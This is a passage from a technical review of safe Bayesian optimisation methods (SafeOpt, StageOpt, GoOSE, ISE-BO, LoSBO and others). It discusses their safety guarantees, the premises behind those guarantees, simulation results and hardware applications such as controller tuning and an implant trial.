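Suppose the true value of q is 0.15 at each edge input. The next candidate outwards is 0.1 away, so with L = 1.6 the algorithm could certify it only if the lower bound on q at the edge input reached 0.16. That is above the true value, so the safe set cannot grow. But each edge input remains an expander until its upper bound, about 0.15 + 0.2/√n after n readings, drops below 0.16, which takes more than 400 readings.

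Separating the peaks takes far fewer readings. The lower peak stops being a maximiser when its upper bound, 0.9 + 0.2/√n, falls below the higher peak's lower bound, 1 − 0.2/√n, which happens after 17 readings at each peak, or 34 in all. However, SafeOpt always measures where the interval is widest, so the 42 inputs receive roughly equal numbers of readings. By the time each peak has had 17, SafeOpt has made about 700 queries, 680 of them at the edge.

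### Expanding first and optimising afterwards

*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) proposed StageOpt, which separates expanding the certified set from searching it for the best input. In the first stage, it measures only expanders, again choosing the one with the widest confidence interval. In the second, it runs GP-UCB or another standard optimiser inside the certified set.

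Separating the stages avoids comparing the width of a safety interval with that of a performance interval. It also suits problems where safety and performance require different measurements. In a clinical trial, for example, researchers could use the first stage to ask a patient only whether a stimulus is comfortable, and leave the slower tests of its benefit until later.

The main simulations used 30 combinations of random functions with ten safe starting points each, and 100 queries per run. StageOpt's first stage ended once the safe set had not grown for ten queries, or after 80 queries. StageOpt expanded the set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good inputs sooner. However, the safety functions had one tenth the amplitude of f, so f's confidence intervals could dominate when SafeOpt compared widths. Part of StageOpt's advantage may therefore come from avoiding this mismatch in scale,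 which rescaling the functions would also reduce.

Sui and colleagues also used StageOpt to choose stimulation patterns for a tetraplegic patient's 32-electrode implant, aiming to strengthen the patient's grip. The algorithm tried no unsafe pattern in 564 trials over ten weeks. The physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, and its patterns clearly outperformed the physicians' best choice after about 400.

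The trial shows that the method can work on a person, but it is weaker evidence that the algorithm chose better than the physicians. It involved one patient and compared the algorithm with a fixed level of performance. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes the patient's condition does not improve. If ten weeks of training strengthened the patient's grip, later patterns would have looked better whichever algorithm had chosen them.

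In the example with the long boundary, StageOpt can do worse than SafeOpt. If the first stage must narrow every expander's interval to below 0.1, StageOpt makes all 680 edge queries before it compares the peaks. With the stopping rule from the simulations, it would stop expanding the safe set after ten queries without growth. That saves 670 queries here, but the rule could end the first stage too early if each of the 40 edge inputs needed several readings before the set could grow.

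### Expanding only towards a goal

*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019), by contrast, presents an algorithm that investigates safety only when an ordinary optimiser proposes an input not yet certified as safe. The algorithm is called GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration). In the paper's one-dimensional example of the problem it addresses, StageOpt makes many measurements near the safety threshold even though the maximum is already known to be safe.

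GoOSE keeps two sets. The pessimistic set contains the inputs it has certified, and only these may be measured. The optimistic set contains every input that it might still be able to certify, given the upper bounds on q and a chosen accuracy ε. One cycle works as follows:

1. The ordinary optimiser proposes an input x\* from the optimistic set.
2. If x\* is in the pessimistic set, GoOSE measures f there and returns to step 1.
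3. Otherwise, it ranks the uncertified inputs by how useful they would be for reaching x\*, for example by the length of the shortest path from each one to x\*.
4. It finds the highest-ranked inputs that a single safe measurement could certify, measures the most uncertain safe input that could do so, and updates both sets.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until x\* either enters the pessimistic set or drops out of the optimistic set. In the latter case, the optimiser has to propose a different input.

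The ranking affects only the order of GoOSE's safety queries. The worst-case guarantee is the same for any ranking, but a bad one wastes measurements. If every uncertified input has the same rank, the search for safe inputs becomes ordinary expansion of the whole safe set.

In simulations with GP-UCB as the optimiser, GoOSE found good inputs faster than SafeOpt and StageOpt on 40 random functions of one input and 10 functions of two inputs. The advantage was larger with two inputs, where more of the boundary was irrelevant. All these tests used the same function for f and q, so inputs at the edge of the safe set tended to have low f.

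The published numbers come from a related problem, finding a safe route across a map. On 800 artificial maps, a method that explores the whole safe region needed about 2.5 times as many samples as GoOSE. Turchetta and colleagues then simulated a rover on 64 routes across real Martian terrain. The rover can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and they set the limit at 25. GoOSE found its first path with 30% of the samples and 38% of the computing time per step that the full-exploration method needed.

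A third method, SEO, also directs its exploration towards the goal but cannot guarantee that it will find a path. It needed 38% of the samples and about five times the computing time. Its exploration cost was 0.7% of full exploration's, compared with 12.7% for GoOSE. Because SEO minimises exploration cost and GoOSE minimises the number of samples, the better choice depends on whether driving or measuring uses more resources.

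With the long boundary, GoOSE makes no edge queries because GP-UCB never proposes an input near the edge or beyond it. This assumes that f is known to be low there. If the model's prior for f beyond the edge has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the upper bound there is 2, higher than either peak. GP-UCB will then keep proposing outside inputs, and GoOSE has to rule them out. With ε = 0.1, this takes four readings at each edge input, or 160 in all. Most of the remaining saving over SafeOpt comes from the accuracy limit, which lets GoOSE abandon expansion that would need very precise measurements.

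### Measuring both goals as information

The ISE criterion from the previous section scores a query by how much it would reveal about whether some other input is safe. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) combines this criterion with a score for how much the query would reveal about the highest safe value of f. Both scores are amounts of information, so the algorithm, ISE-BO, can compare them directly. It queries the safe input where the larger of the two scores is highest.

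The score for the optimum comes from max-value entropy search, a method that Wang and Jegelka published in 2017. Let f\* be a possible value of the optimum, and let

θ = (f\* − μ(x)) / σ(x)

be the number of posterior standard deviations by which f\* exceeds the predicted value at x. With φ for the standard normal density, the score is

θφ(θ) / (2Φ(θ)) − ln Φ(θ),

averaged over sampled values of f\*.

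| Predicted f, in standard deviations below f\* | Information about the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.01 |

In the earlier ISE example, a query at the edge of the safe set had an information gain of 0.31 about the safety of another input. ISE-BO would choose that query over any input whose predicted f is clearly more than one standard deviation below f\*, but it would choose a more promising input over that query.

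On the long boundary, ISE-BO would take only a few readings at each edge input before moving to the peaks, whereas SafeOpt takes 17. By the ISE score, another reading at an edge input would gain about 0.08 after one earlier reading, 0.02 after two, and less than 0.01 after four. Repeated readings reduce the noise at the edge input, but most of the remaining uncertainty about its outer neighbour comes from the distance between them. ISE-BO would still visit the whole edge, because the safety score does not depend on whether f could be high on the other side.

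Bottero and colleagues first compared the methods on 50 pairs of random functions with two inputs and 100 queries per run. ISE-BO and SafeOpt performed about equally well, whether f and q were the same function or independent. Unconstrained search violated the safety limit hundreds of times as often as either method.

ISE-BO did better on a one-dimensional function chosen to be difficult for SafeOpt. The best safe input lay on the far side of a stretch where q was barely above zero, so the algorithm had to measure q very precisely to get across. ISE-BO first examined a local optimum on the near side and then crossed. SafeOpt took longer when its Lipschitz constant was too high or too low. ISE-BO also found better inputs in four and six dimensions when measurements were noisier in one half of the domain, because its score takes the noise into account. On a simulated rotating pendulum, the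 two methods again performed about equally.

In the 2024 paper, Bottero and colleagues also strengthen the theory behind ISE. They define a reachable set without a Lipschitz constant. At each step, this set adds the inputs that every GP with valid confidence intervals would certify once q was known to within ε on the current set. They prove that, for a finite list of candidates, ISE eventually certifies the whole reachable set with high probability. A remaining practical limit is that the comparison of the two scores works best when f and q have similar scales.

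### Measuring inside to learn about the outside

Hübotter, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *Information-based Transductive Active Learning*, treat safe optimisation as a case of a more general problem. Their method, ITL, has a set A of targets whose values matter and a set S of inputs that it can measure. The two sets may overlap, or have no inputs in common. ITL chooses the accessible input x whose reading y gives the most information about f on the targets:

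I(f(A); y) = ½ log [ s²(x) / s²(x | f(A)) ].

Here s²(x) is the current predicted variance of the reading, and s²(x | f(A)) is the variance it would have if the values at all the targets were known. A large ratio means the reading and the targets are closely related.

Suppose f has been measured once, at x = 0, with a lengthscale and prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01. ITL may measure only between 0 and 0.5, but the target is at 1.5. A second reading at 0 gives almost no information about the target, one at 0.3 gives 0.21 nats, and one at 0.5 gives 0.33 nats, so ITL measures at 0.5, the accessible input closest to the target. With several targets, the formula also accounts for the correlations between them, so ITL may choose a reading that gives a little information about many targets over one that gives a lot about a single target.

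Bottero and colleagues, who describe ITL as parallel, independent work, note that it becomes a safe optimiser if S is the certified safe set and A contains every input that could still be the maximum. Like GoOSE, ITL uses queries to learn about inputs outside the safe set only when f might be high there, but it needs no separate ranking of intermediate inputs. ISE stops investigating an input once its safety is clear, while ITL keeps reducing uncertainty about the value of f at the inputs in A.

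With the long boundary, the only targets are the two peaks, so measuring at the edge isn't useful for ITL. If f is unknown beyond the edge, the inputs outside it also become targets, and measuring at the edge becomes useful again.

### When full expansion pays off

Expanding the whole safe set makes sense when the best input could be anywhere in it and the inputs along the way look unpromising. Suppose a third peak, of height 2, lies beyond part of the edge in the example, and q is high enough there for the safe set to grow. A method that only searches for high f inside the current set would choose between the peaks of 1.0 and 0.9 and never find the third. This is how Safe-UCB got stuck on the random functions.

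Bottero and colleagues found the same weakness in max-value entropy search restricted to the safe set. It matched ISE-BO when f and q were the same function, because the edge of the safe set was then often a promising place for the optimum. It did very poorly when the two functions were independent. Tests with a single function can therefore miss a failure to expand the safe set, and they don't show how well GoOSE performs when f and q are unrelated.

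GoOSE and ITL can find the third peak only if it is plausible under the model of f. If the fitted lengthscale of f is too long, a few low readings near the edge will wrongly rule out high values beyond it, and neither method will explore there. SafeOpt and StageOpt avoid this problem because their expanders depend only on q. Full expansion therefore protects against errors in the model of f, although it relies just as heavily on the model of q.

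A complete map of the safe region is also useful after the run. If a clinic decides to optimise a different movement with the same implant, the old data on comfort remain valid and the search can begin from the whole safe set. If the first run had gone straight to one optimum, the clinic would have to resume exploring the safe region.

The number of measurements needed to map the safe region grows quickly with the number of inputs. If the safe region fills a grid with 25 values for each input, its border contains 2 candidates with one input, 96 with two, and 3,458 with three. Neighbouring candidates share information, so an algorithm does not need to measure them all, but the share of the border that each measurement covers shrinks quickly as inputs are added. Fully expanding the safe region is often practical with one or two inputs if the function is smooth. With more inputs, it is worthwhile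 only if measurements take little time or money, or if the map itself is useful.

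## The safety guarantee and its premises

SafeOpt and its successors select queries differently, but they all query only inputs that their confidence bounds certify as safe. If the bounds are correct at every input and every step, no query can be unsafe. Sui and colleagues used this idea to prove a safety theorem for SafeOpt. The theorem's premises concern the unknown system, and an experimenter often cannot check them.

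### The theorem

Sui and colleagues prove the theorem for a single function that determines both performance and safety, so here q is also the function to maximise. They assume that:

1. The initial safe set S₀ contains at least one input, and all its inputs are safe.
2. q changes by at most L per unit of distance.
3. The RKHS norm of q under the GP's kernel is at most B.
4. The noise averages zero, whatever happened earlier in the run, and never exceeds a known bound.
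5. The scaling factor β follows a formula that depends on B, the noise and the number of readings.

Let δ be the accepted probability of failure for the whole run, and let ε be the desired accuracy. With probability at least 1 − δ, both of the following statements are true:

q(xₙ) ≥ 0 for every query n, and

q(x̂ₙ) ≥ q\* − ε for every n ≥ n\*.

Here x̂ₙ is the certified input with the highest lower bound, and q\* is the best value in the reachable safe set R̄_ε(S₀). The number n\* is the smallest n for which

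n / (βₙ² Γₙ) ≥ C (|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1) / ε², with C = 8 / ln(1 + 1/τ²).

The vertical bars mean the number of inputs in the set. Γₙ is the maximum information about q that can be gained from n readings, which is the largest value of ½ ln det(I + K/τ²) over all choices of n inputs.

The probability δ refers only to measurement noise, because q is fixed. If the premises hold, at most a fraction δ of repeated runs on the same machine would contain an unsafe query. The single-query tolerance described earlier instead limits the probability of an unsafe result averaged over the GP's posterior distribution over functions.

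### From correct bounds to safe queries

Suppose that every confidence interval Cₙ(x) contains the true value q(x), for all inputs and all steps. The inputs in S₀ are safe by assumption. Now suppose that every input in Sₙ₋₁ is safe, and let x′ be an input that the algorithm adds at step n. SafeOpt adds x′ only if some x in Sₙ₋₁ satisfies lₙ(x) − L d(x, x′) ≥ 0. Therefore

q(x′) ≥ q(x) − L d(x, x′) ≥ lₙ(x) − L d(x, x′) ≥ 0.

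The slope limit gives the left-hand inequality, and the correct interval at x gives the middle one. Every input in Sₙ is therefore safe, and by induction this is true at every step. The algorithm queries only inputs in Sₙ, so every query is safe.

The argument holds however the algorithm chooses among the certified inputs, even if its acquisition function favours the edge of the safe set, and δ does not have to be divided among the queries. The proof is shorter if the algorithm uses the GP's lower bounds directly. An input x′ then enters the set because its own lower bound is nonnegative, so q(x′) ≥ lₙ(x′) ≥ 0, and the proof does not need L.

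### How large β has to be

What remains is to make all the intervals correct at once with probability 1 − δ. With B as a bound on the norm itself and β as the multiplier of the standard deviation, the original formula is

βₙ = √(2B² + 300 Γₙ ln³(n/δ)).

In the running example, with a prior variance and lengthscale of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, this gives a β of at least 136 when δ = 0.05. The resulting confidence intervals are too wide to be useful in practice. The formula for n\* is just as loose. For q(x) = 1 − 0.6x and ε = 0.1, it gives more than 100 million measurements on a list of 21 candidates.

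Fiedler and colleagues review two tighter formulas. Chowdhury and Gopalan proved in 2017 that it is enough to use

βₙ = B + R √(2(Γₙ + 1 + ln(1/δ))),

where R describes the noise. Large errors must be at least as rare as they would be under Gaussian noise with standard deviation R, a condition called R-subgaussian. Noise that never exceeds R also qualifies. The formula requires the GP's noise variance to be at least 1, and Γₙ is hard to compute because it is a maximum over all possible sets of inputs.

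The other formula, which Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe published in 2021, uses the inputs that the algorithm has actually measured. For τ² ≤ 1, it is

βₙ = B + (R/τ) √(ln det(I + K/τ²) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

A program can compute this from the kernel matrix K, which it already needs for the GP. After one reading in the example, with R = τ = 0.1, the determinant is 101 and β = B + 3.26. A second reading at x = 0.5 raises β to B + 3.71, but a repeat at x = 0 raises it only to B + 3.36, because a repeated reading adds less information.

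The table shows how these choices affect the first step of the worked example, where the only data is a reading of 1 at x = 0. The safe set consists of S₀ and every point where the GP's lower bound meets the safety threshold. The formulas use δ = 0.05.

| How β is set | β | Estimated safe set |
|---|---|---|
| Single-query tolerance of 0.05 | 1.645 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Common constant | 2 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Kernel-matrix formula, B = 2 | 5.26 | 0 to 0.1 |
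| Kernel-matrix formula, B = 10 | 13.26 | 0 only |
| Original formula, B = 2 | At least 136 | 0 only |

With B = 10, no number of readings at x = 0 would certify x = 0.1 as safe using the lower bound at 0.1, because even if q(0) were known exactly, the mean at 0.1 would be only ten standard deviations above zero. However, SafeOpt's slope rule with L = 1.6 would add x = 0.1 to the safe set after three readings of 1 at x = 0.

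### Using a constant instead

Users have mostly avoided these formulas. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) write in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that, to their knowledge, all previous implementations of SafeOpt-type algorithms had replaced the valid β with a heuristic, usually a constant such as 2. The theorem does not apply to implementations that make this replacement.

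Fiedler and colleagues (2024) measured the consequences in simulation. They generated 100 random functions of one input, each with an RKHS norm of 10, and set a safety threshold for each so that part of the range was unsafe. They ran each algorithm 10,000 times on each function, with 20 queries per run. The GP used the correct kernel. The algorithms that used the kernel-matrix formula had δ = 0.01, so at most 1% of runs on any function should have contained an unsafe query.

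| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.9% | 88.8% |
| Computed β, norm understated as 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.2% | 88.8% |
| Computed β, correct norm of 10 | 0 | 0 | 30.4% | 82.5% |
| Computed β, norm overstated as 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.3% | 76.7% |
| Lipschitz-only rule (LoSBO) | 0 | 0 | 0.02% | 90.9% |

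Final performance measures how far the recommended input lies above the safety threshold, as a percentage of the distance for the best input.

On the worst function, setting β = 2 led to unsafe queries in 2,862 of 10,000 runs, and computing β with the understated norm led to them in 1,338. Computing β with the correct norm led to no unsafe queries in the million runs across all 100 functions.

The averages are much lower than these figures. With the understated norm, the average is 0.86%, which is even below the guaranteed maximum of 1%. But the theorem limits the failure rate to at most δ for each function separately, and an experimenter has only one machine, which could resemble the worst function.

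A related experiment tested the intervals without SafeOpt. For each of 100 functions with norm 10, Fiedler and colleagues drew 10,000 data sets of 100 random readings and fitted a GP with the correct kernel. With β = 2, the true function left the confidence band somewhere for an average of 27% of the data sets. The failure rate varied greatly, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. An interval that misses the function endangers a run only if its lower bound is too high and the algorithm uses that bound to certify an input as safe.

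Fiedler and colleagues object to adjusting β until the violations stop, because the original problem allows no unsafe trials from the first query on, including any made to tune the algorithm. For the same reason, they did not compare the performance of valid and tuned values of β. A user who can tolerate a few violations can reasonably tune β, but the result is a cautious optimiser without SafeOpt's guarantee.

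### Bounding the RKHS norm

The computed β is valid only if B is at least as large as the norm of q. For a sum of kernel functions, q(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ), the squared norm is

‖q‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ),

and every other function in the space is a limit of such sums. The norm is large when q changes a lot over a short distance. Under a Gaussian kernel with a prior variance of 1, any function that falls from 1 to −1 within one lengthscale has a norm of at least 2.3. If the fall takes half a lengthscale the minimum is 4.1, and for a quarter it is 8.1.

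It is a mild assumption that some finite B exists. Sui and colleagues point out that with a finite list of candidates and a suitably flexible kernel, every function has a finite norm. It is harder to find a value for B. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical characterisations of the norm, including one that treats it as an energy with a heavy penalty on high frequencies. They found no way to get a numerical upper limit from realistic engineering knowledge, except in trivial cases.

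Without further assumptions, measurements give only a lower limit on the norm. Noise-free values of 1 at x = 0 and 0.8 at x = 0.5 would show that the norm is at least 1.02, but q could still have a narrow dip between them and a much larger norm. Stenger and colleagues mention bounds that use an estimated norm. These bounds assume that the roughness of q elsewhere can be inferred from the readings so far, so the user still has to judge the unmeasured part of the function.

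Choosing a very large B protects safety but reduces exploration. In the simulations, setting B to twice its correct value raised the share of runs that never started from 30% to 68%. Users also have little basis for judging what counts as very large, because the scale of the norm depends on the kernel.

### The kernel and its hyperparameters

The norm depends on the lengthscale, and a lengthscale that is too long can make it infinite. For example, the safety function exp(−x²/2), a single Gaussian bump, has a norm of 1 under the Gaussian kernel with lengthscale 1. Its norm is infinite under any Gaussian kernel with lengthscale √2 or more, so the formula gives no valid finite β on a continuous range.

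Errors in the other direction are less harmful. If q has norm B under a Gaussian kernel with lengthscale ℓ, then under a shorter lengthscale ℓ′ its norm is at most

B (ℓ/ℓ′)^(d/2),

where d is the number of inputs. Halving the lengthscale with two inputs, for example, at most doubles the norm. A user who deliberately chooses a short lengthscale and raises B by this factor keeps the guarantee but needs more measurements. This supports the advice of Berkenkamp and colleagues to fix the lengthscale in advance and err towards short values.

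Fiedler and colleagues tested a lengthscale four times too long, using a Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions than the Gaussian kernel. SafeOpt with the computed β became unsafe even though it used the correct norm for the true kernel. They report unsafe queries in 12.57% of all runs, but also report 943 unsafe runs in 10,000 (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures cannot both be right, because the average rate across functions cannot exceed the worst function's rate, but both are far above the 1% limit.

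A lengthscale one fifth of the correct value slowed both SafeOpt and LoSBO more than the long one did. Using a Gaussian kernel for functions that came from a Matérn kernel with the same lengthscale made almost no difference to performance, so in these tests the choice of lengthscale mattered more than the choice of kernel family.

The theorem also assumes that the kernel stays fixed. If the algorithm refits the lengthscale during the run, the kernel depends on the same noisy readings that the intervals are meant to cover, and the proof no longer applies.

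### Noise of another kind

The formulas for β need a value for R and assume that large errors are very rare. In many applications, a sensor specification or repeated measurements at a known safe input can supply R, so this premise is easier to satisfy than the one about B. It can still fail, because network delays and radar measurements can produce extreme errors far more often than a Gaussian distribution predicts, and the noise in a tuning experiment may depend on the setting being tested.

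Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, replace this premise with the assumption that the user can draw random samples from the noise distribution. At each step n, their algorithm draws m simulated errors and uses the largest absolute value, Eₙ, as a bound on the real error. With one measured function, m has to satisfy

(1 − ν)ᵐ ≤ 6κ / (π²n²),

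where ν is the accepted probability that the real error exceeds Eₙ, and κ is the risk that the sampling produces too low a bound at any step of the run. With both set to 0.01, this takes 508 samples at the first step and 1,425 at the hundredth.

The scaling factor then becomes

βₙ = B + √(λₘₐₓ) √(E₁² + … + Eₙ²) / τ,

where λₘₐₓ, the largest eigenvalue of K(K + τ²I)⁻¹, is always below 1. The formula works for heavy-tailed noise and for noise that varies between inputs. Tokmak and colleagues tested the method on synthetic functions and on controller tuning for a simulated robot arm.

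This generality widens the intervals, because the formula allows every error to be as large as its bound. In the running example, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 and 25 readings spread evenly from 0 to 2, the scenario formula gives a β of about B + 17, and the kernel-matrix formula gives about B + 5. The probability ν also applies to each step separately, so a long run needs a smaller ν. The user must still know the RKHS norm, and must know the noise distribution well enough to simulate it.

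### Relying on the slope limit alone

Fiedler and colleagues argue that safety should depend only on quantities that practitioners can interpret, such as the slope limit L and the noise bound E in LoSBO. After a safety reading z at x, LoSBO adds x′ to the safe set if z − E − L d(x, x′) ≥ 0.

To see that this is safe, write the reading as z = q(x) + e, with |e| ≤ E. Then

q(x′) ≥ q(x) − L d(x, x′) = z − e − L d(x, x′) ≥ z − E − L d(x, x′) ≥ 0.

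If the starting inputs are safe, every later query is certain to be safe, with no failure probability δ. The proof uses neither the kernel nor β, so the user can refit the lengthscale or change β during a run to improve exploration. The noise bound may also vary with the input or over time, and another increasing function of distance can replace the linear slope limit.

LoSBO needs less prior knowledge than SafeOpt with a computed β. For a Gaussian kernel with prior variance s² and lengthscale ℓ, a norm bound B implies a slope limit of Bs/ℓ. A slope limit does not imply a norm bound, since a function with a gentle slope but a sharp kink has an infinite norm under a Gaussian kernel. A slope limit also has a physical meaning, such as the largest change in pressure per unit of engine speed.

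A reliable value for L is still hard to find. Estimating it from measurements on the machine is circular, because those measurements already have to be safe. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe suggest using physical knowledge or a high-fidelity simulation instead, and Stenger and colleagues suggest a sensitivity analysis. A simulation can miss even a single steep drop in the real system, which would invalidate the guarantee. The noise must also have an absolute bound, so the guarantee covers Gaussian noise only if the user cuts off its tails and accepts a small risk.

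LoSBO also uses its data less efficiently, because it judges each reading separately instead of averaging. In the running example with L = 1.6 and E = 0.3, a reading must reach 0.46 to certify a candidate 0.1 away. If the true value at an input is 0.3, the safe set expands from there only when the error is at least +0.16. Repeating the measurement only gives more chances of such an error. A GP could average the repeated readings and become more certain that the value is close to 0.3.

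LoSBO also has no exploration guarantee. SafeOpt's proof that it eventually covers the reachable set relies on the GP's bounds also determining the safe set, which they don't do in LoSBO. With an overconfident GP, LoSBO could therefore fail to identify any certified input that can expand the safe set, even when one exists. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that this can happen but did not see it in their experiments.

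LoSBO's strong results in the table depend partly on favourable settings. Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function and added only 10%, which no experimenter could do on a real machine. The starting inputs also came from the safe interval that contained the function's maximum, so no method had to cross an unsafe region to reach it.

In these tests, E was twice the true noise bound. Setting E to the true bound would be enough for safety, but a safe input near the boundary could then return a negative reading and trigger an unnecessary emergency stop. With E doubled, every certified input has a true value at least as large as the noise bound, so no reading falls below zero.

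LoS-GP-UCB, a variant of LoSBO, does not need a list of candidates. LoSBO's safe set is a union of balls, each centred on a measured input whose reading is high enough and each with radius (z − E)/L, so an ordinary optimiser can search each ball for the highest upper confidence bound. On one-dimensional functions, LoS-GP-UCB performed slightly worse than LoSBO but better than SafeOpt with the computed β. Fiedler and colleagues also ran it on test functions with two, six and ten inputs.

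### When the system changes

The theorem assumes that q stays the same throughout the run. A machine that wears or heats up violates this premise, and even a starting input can become unsafe. More readings do not help if the old ones no longer reflect how the machine behaves. SafeOpt's original rule is especially vulnerable because its safe set never shrinks.

Stenger and colleagues describe two ways to deal with outdated readings. One is to include time as an input to the GP, as Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer did. The other is to keep an ordinary GP but delete old data, either with a sliding window or by resetting the model after detecting a change. One group combined change detection with safe optimisation to tune the position controller of a quadcopter whose dynamics changed. Another included time in a safe optimiser and tested it on a simulated axis drive whose damping drifted steadily.

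If the model includes time, the safe set can shrink without any new measurement. In the running example, suppose the correlation between q now and q earlier falls by 1% with each query. After the first reading of 1 at x = 0, the single-query test with a tolerance of 0.05 would certify that input for another 15 queries. At the sixteenth, the input would fail the test unless newer readings nearby had reduced the uncertainty. The algorithm therefore has to use some of its queries to check known settings again.

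Modeling drift replaces the premise that the system is constant with a premise about how fast it changes. If the machine drifts faster than the model assumes, the algorithm relies on old readings for too long. Deleting earlier data after detecting a change avoids the need to specify a drift rate, but the algorithm may detect the change only after an unsafe query. Either approach can fail if a fault occurs suddenly.

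### When the danger is not in the safety reading

The theorem protects only against q falling below zero. Neither a larger β nor a correct norm would have prevented the quadrotor crash described earlier, because the safety function did not measure the danger. LoSBO has the same limitation.

Some failures produce only a failure label, without a measured safety value. Stenger and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, which they call learning with crash constraints. One remedy is a fixed penalty like Schillinger's, and another is to add an artificial data point based on a pessimistic GP prediction. These remedies steer later queries away from the failure but don't supply the measured value that SafeOpt's proof assumes.

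### Limiting the rate of violations

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, drop the assumptions about q and allow some unsafe queries. Their method, SAFE-BOCP, guarantees that

(number of unsafe queries in T steps) / T ≤ α,

where the user chooses a rate α above zero. The guarantee holds whatever the norm, slope or shape of q, provided that the safety readings are free of noise.

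The method builds on online conformal prediction, which uses feedback about past predictions to adjust the uncertainty intervals of later ones. The GP's intervals can therefore be wrong at first without breaking the limit on the whole run.

A cruder rule shows why such a guarantee needs no assumptions about q. With α = 0.05 and 40 queries, up to two queries may be unsafe. An algorithm could explore freely until it had made two unsafe queries, then measure only at a known safe input. It would stay within the limit for any q, though it might learn very little. The GP and the adjusted intervals are meant to make better use of the permitted violations.

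Noisy safety readings don't show for certain which queries were unsafe. In this case, Zhang and colleagues guarantee the rate with probability at least 1 − δ, and the algorithm chooses queries more cautiously to allow for this uncertainty. This version still assumes a known limit on how often the noise makes a reading much too high.

The guarantee limits how often violations occur, but not how severe they are. It suits a tuning task in which a bad setting wastes a batch of material or ends a trial early. But for the fuel injection system with 250 runs, a 5% violation rate would allow 12 unsafe runs, and a single run far above the pressure limit could destroy the hardware.

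### The record on hardware

Safe optimisers with a constant β have nevertheless worked on many real machines. The 2026 review by Stenger and colleagues covers 110 studies that used Bayesian optimisation to tune controllers or robots directly on hardware. Of these, 16 used safe exploration and 57 used Bayesian optimisation without extensions. Some studies belong to more than one category.

Of the 16 safe studies, six used laboratory demonstrators such as quadrotors and pendulums. The others used systems including a free-electron laser, an autonomous racing car, a legged robot, and industrial precision motion systems. The racing car study reported the safety violations mentioned earlier. According to the review, most practical applications of safe optimisation set β to a constant such as 2 or 3.

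This record shows that the heuristic is useful, but it cannot show that unsafe queries are rare enough for hard safety requirements. In Fiedler and colleagues' simulations, 96% of runs with β = 2 were safe on average. At that rate, 16 studies of one run each would have a 52% chance of seeing no violations. Published studies also probably leave out some runs that ended badly.

Common practice also makes β = 2 safer than it looks. Stenger and colleagues report that most users choose Matérn kernels with short lengthscales, which widen the confidence intervals at points between measurements. In the running example, halving the lengthscale reduces the safe distance after the first reading from 0.4 to 0.2, much as a larger β would. This caution comes from the user's choice of lengthscale, and the theorem does not quantify the remaining risk.

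Fiedler and colleagues and Stenger and colleagues both describe the resulting behaviour as "cautious". Such caution is adequate when a violation wastes time or breaks a replaceable part, and a stop mechanism can limit the damage. When a single violation is unacceptable, a constant β is hard to justify, and a better basis for safety is a slope limit that engineers can defend for the particular machine.

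## Safe regions cut off from the starting data

A system's safe inputs can form separate regions with unsafe inputs between them. If all the starting data lie in one region, the methods described so far usually stay there, even if the best input is in another.

### Why expansion stops at the gap

Take the safety function q(x) = cos(πx/3) for x between 0 and 6. The safe inputs form two intervals, from 0 to 1.5 and from 4.5 to 6, and q falls to −1 at x = 3. Suppose the run starts at x = 0 and f increases with x, so the best safe input is x = 6.

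SafeOpt's slope rule can never cross this gap. To certify x′ from a safe input x, it needs q(x) to be at least L d(x, x′). Let x be in the near interval, x′ in the far one, and b an unsafe input between them. Because q(b) is negative,

q(x) ≤ q(b) + L d(x, b) < L d(x, b) < L d(x, x′).

The far input therefore fails the test even if the algorithm has the exact value of q(x), no matter how narrow the gap is. With a Gaussian kernel, the same argument applies to rules that use an RKHS norm instead of the slope limit, such as the one Tokmak and colleagues use.

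Rules based on GP lower bounds can sometimes cross a narrow gap between safe regions, but they fail across a wide one because the predictions return to the prior. Suppose the algorithm has readings at 0, 0.75 and 1.5 that match the true values. The GP has a lengthscale and prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01. The table gives the probability of safety at points further out for two prior means.

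| Input x | True q | P(safe), prior mean 0 | P(safe), prior mean 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| 4.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

With a prior mean of zero, no useful tolerance permits a query at the best input.

Li, Duennbier and colleagues (2024), in *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer*, turn this observation into a theorem. Suppose there are n readings, all so far from x that the kernel value between x and each of them is at most δ. If the mean square of the readings is at most 1, the posterior formulas imply

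μ(x) ≤ nδ/τ²  and  σ²(x) ≥ s² − nδ²/τ²,

where s² is the prior variance. The probability of safety is therefore at most

Φ( (nδ/τ²) / √(s² − nδ²/τ²) ),

provided that the quantity under the root is positive. As x moves away from the data, δ shrinks and the bound falls towards one half. The acquisition function plays no part in the argument, so the limit applies to safe active learning and safe optimisation alike.

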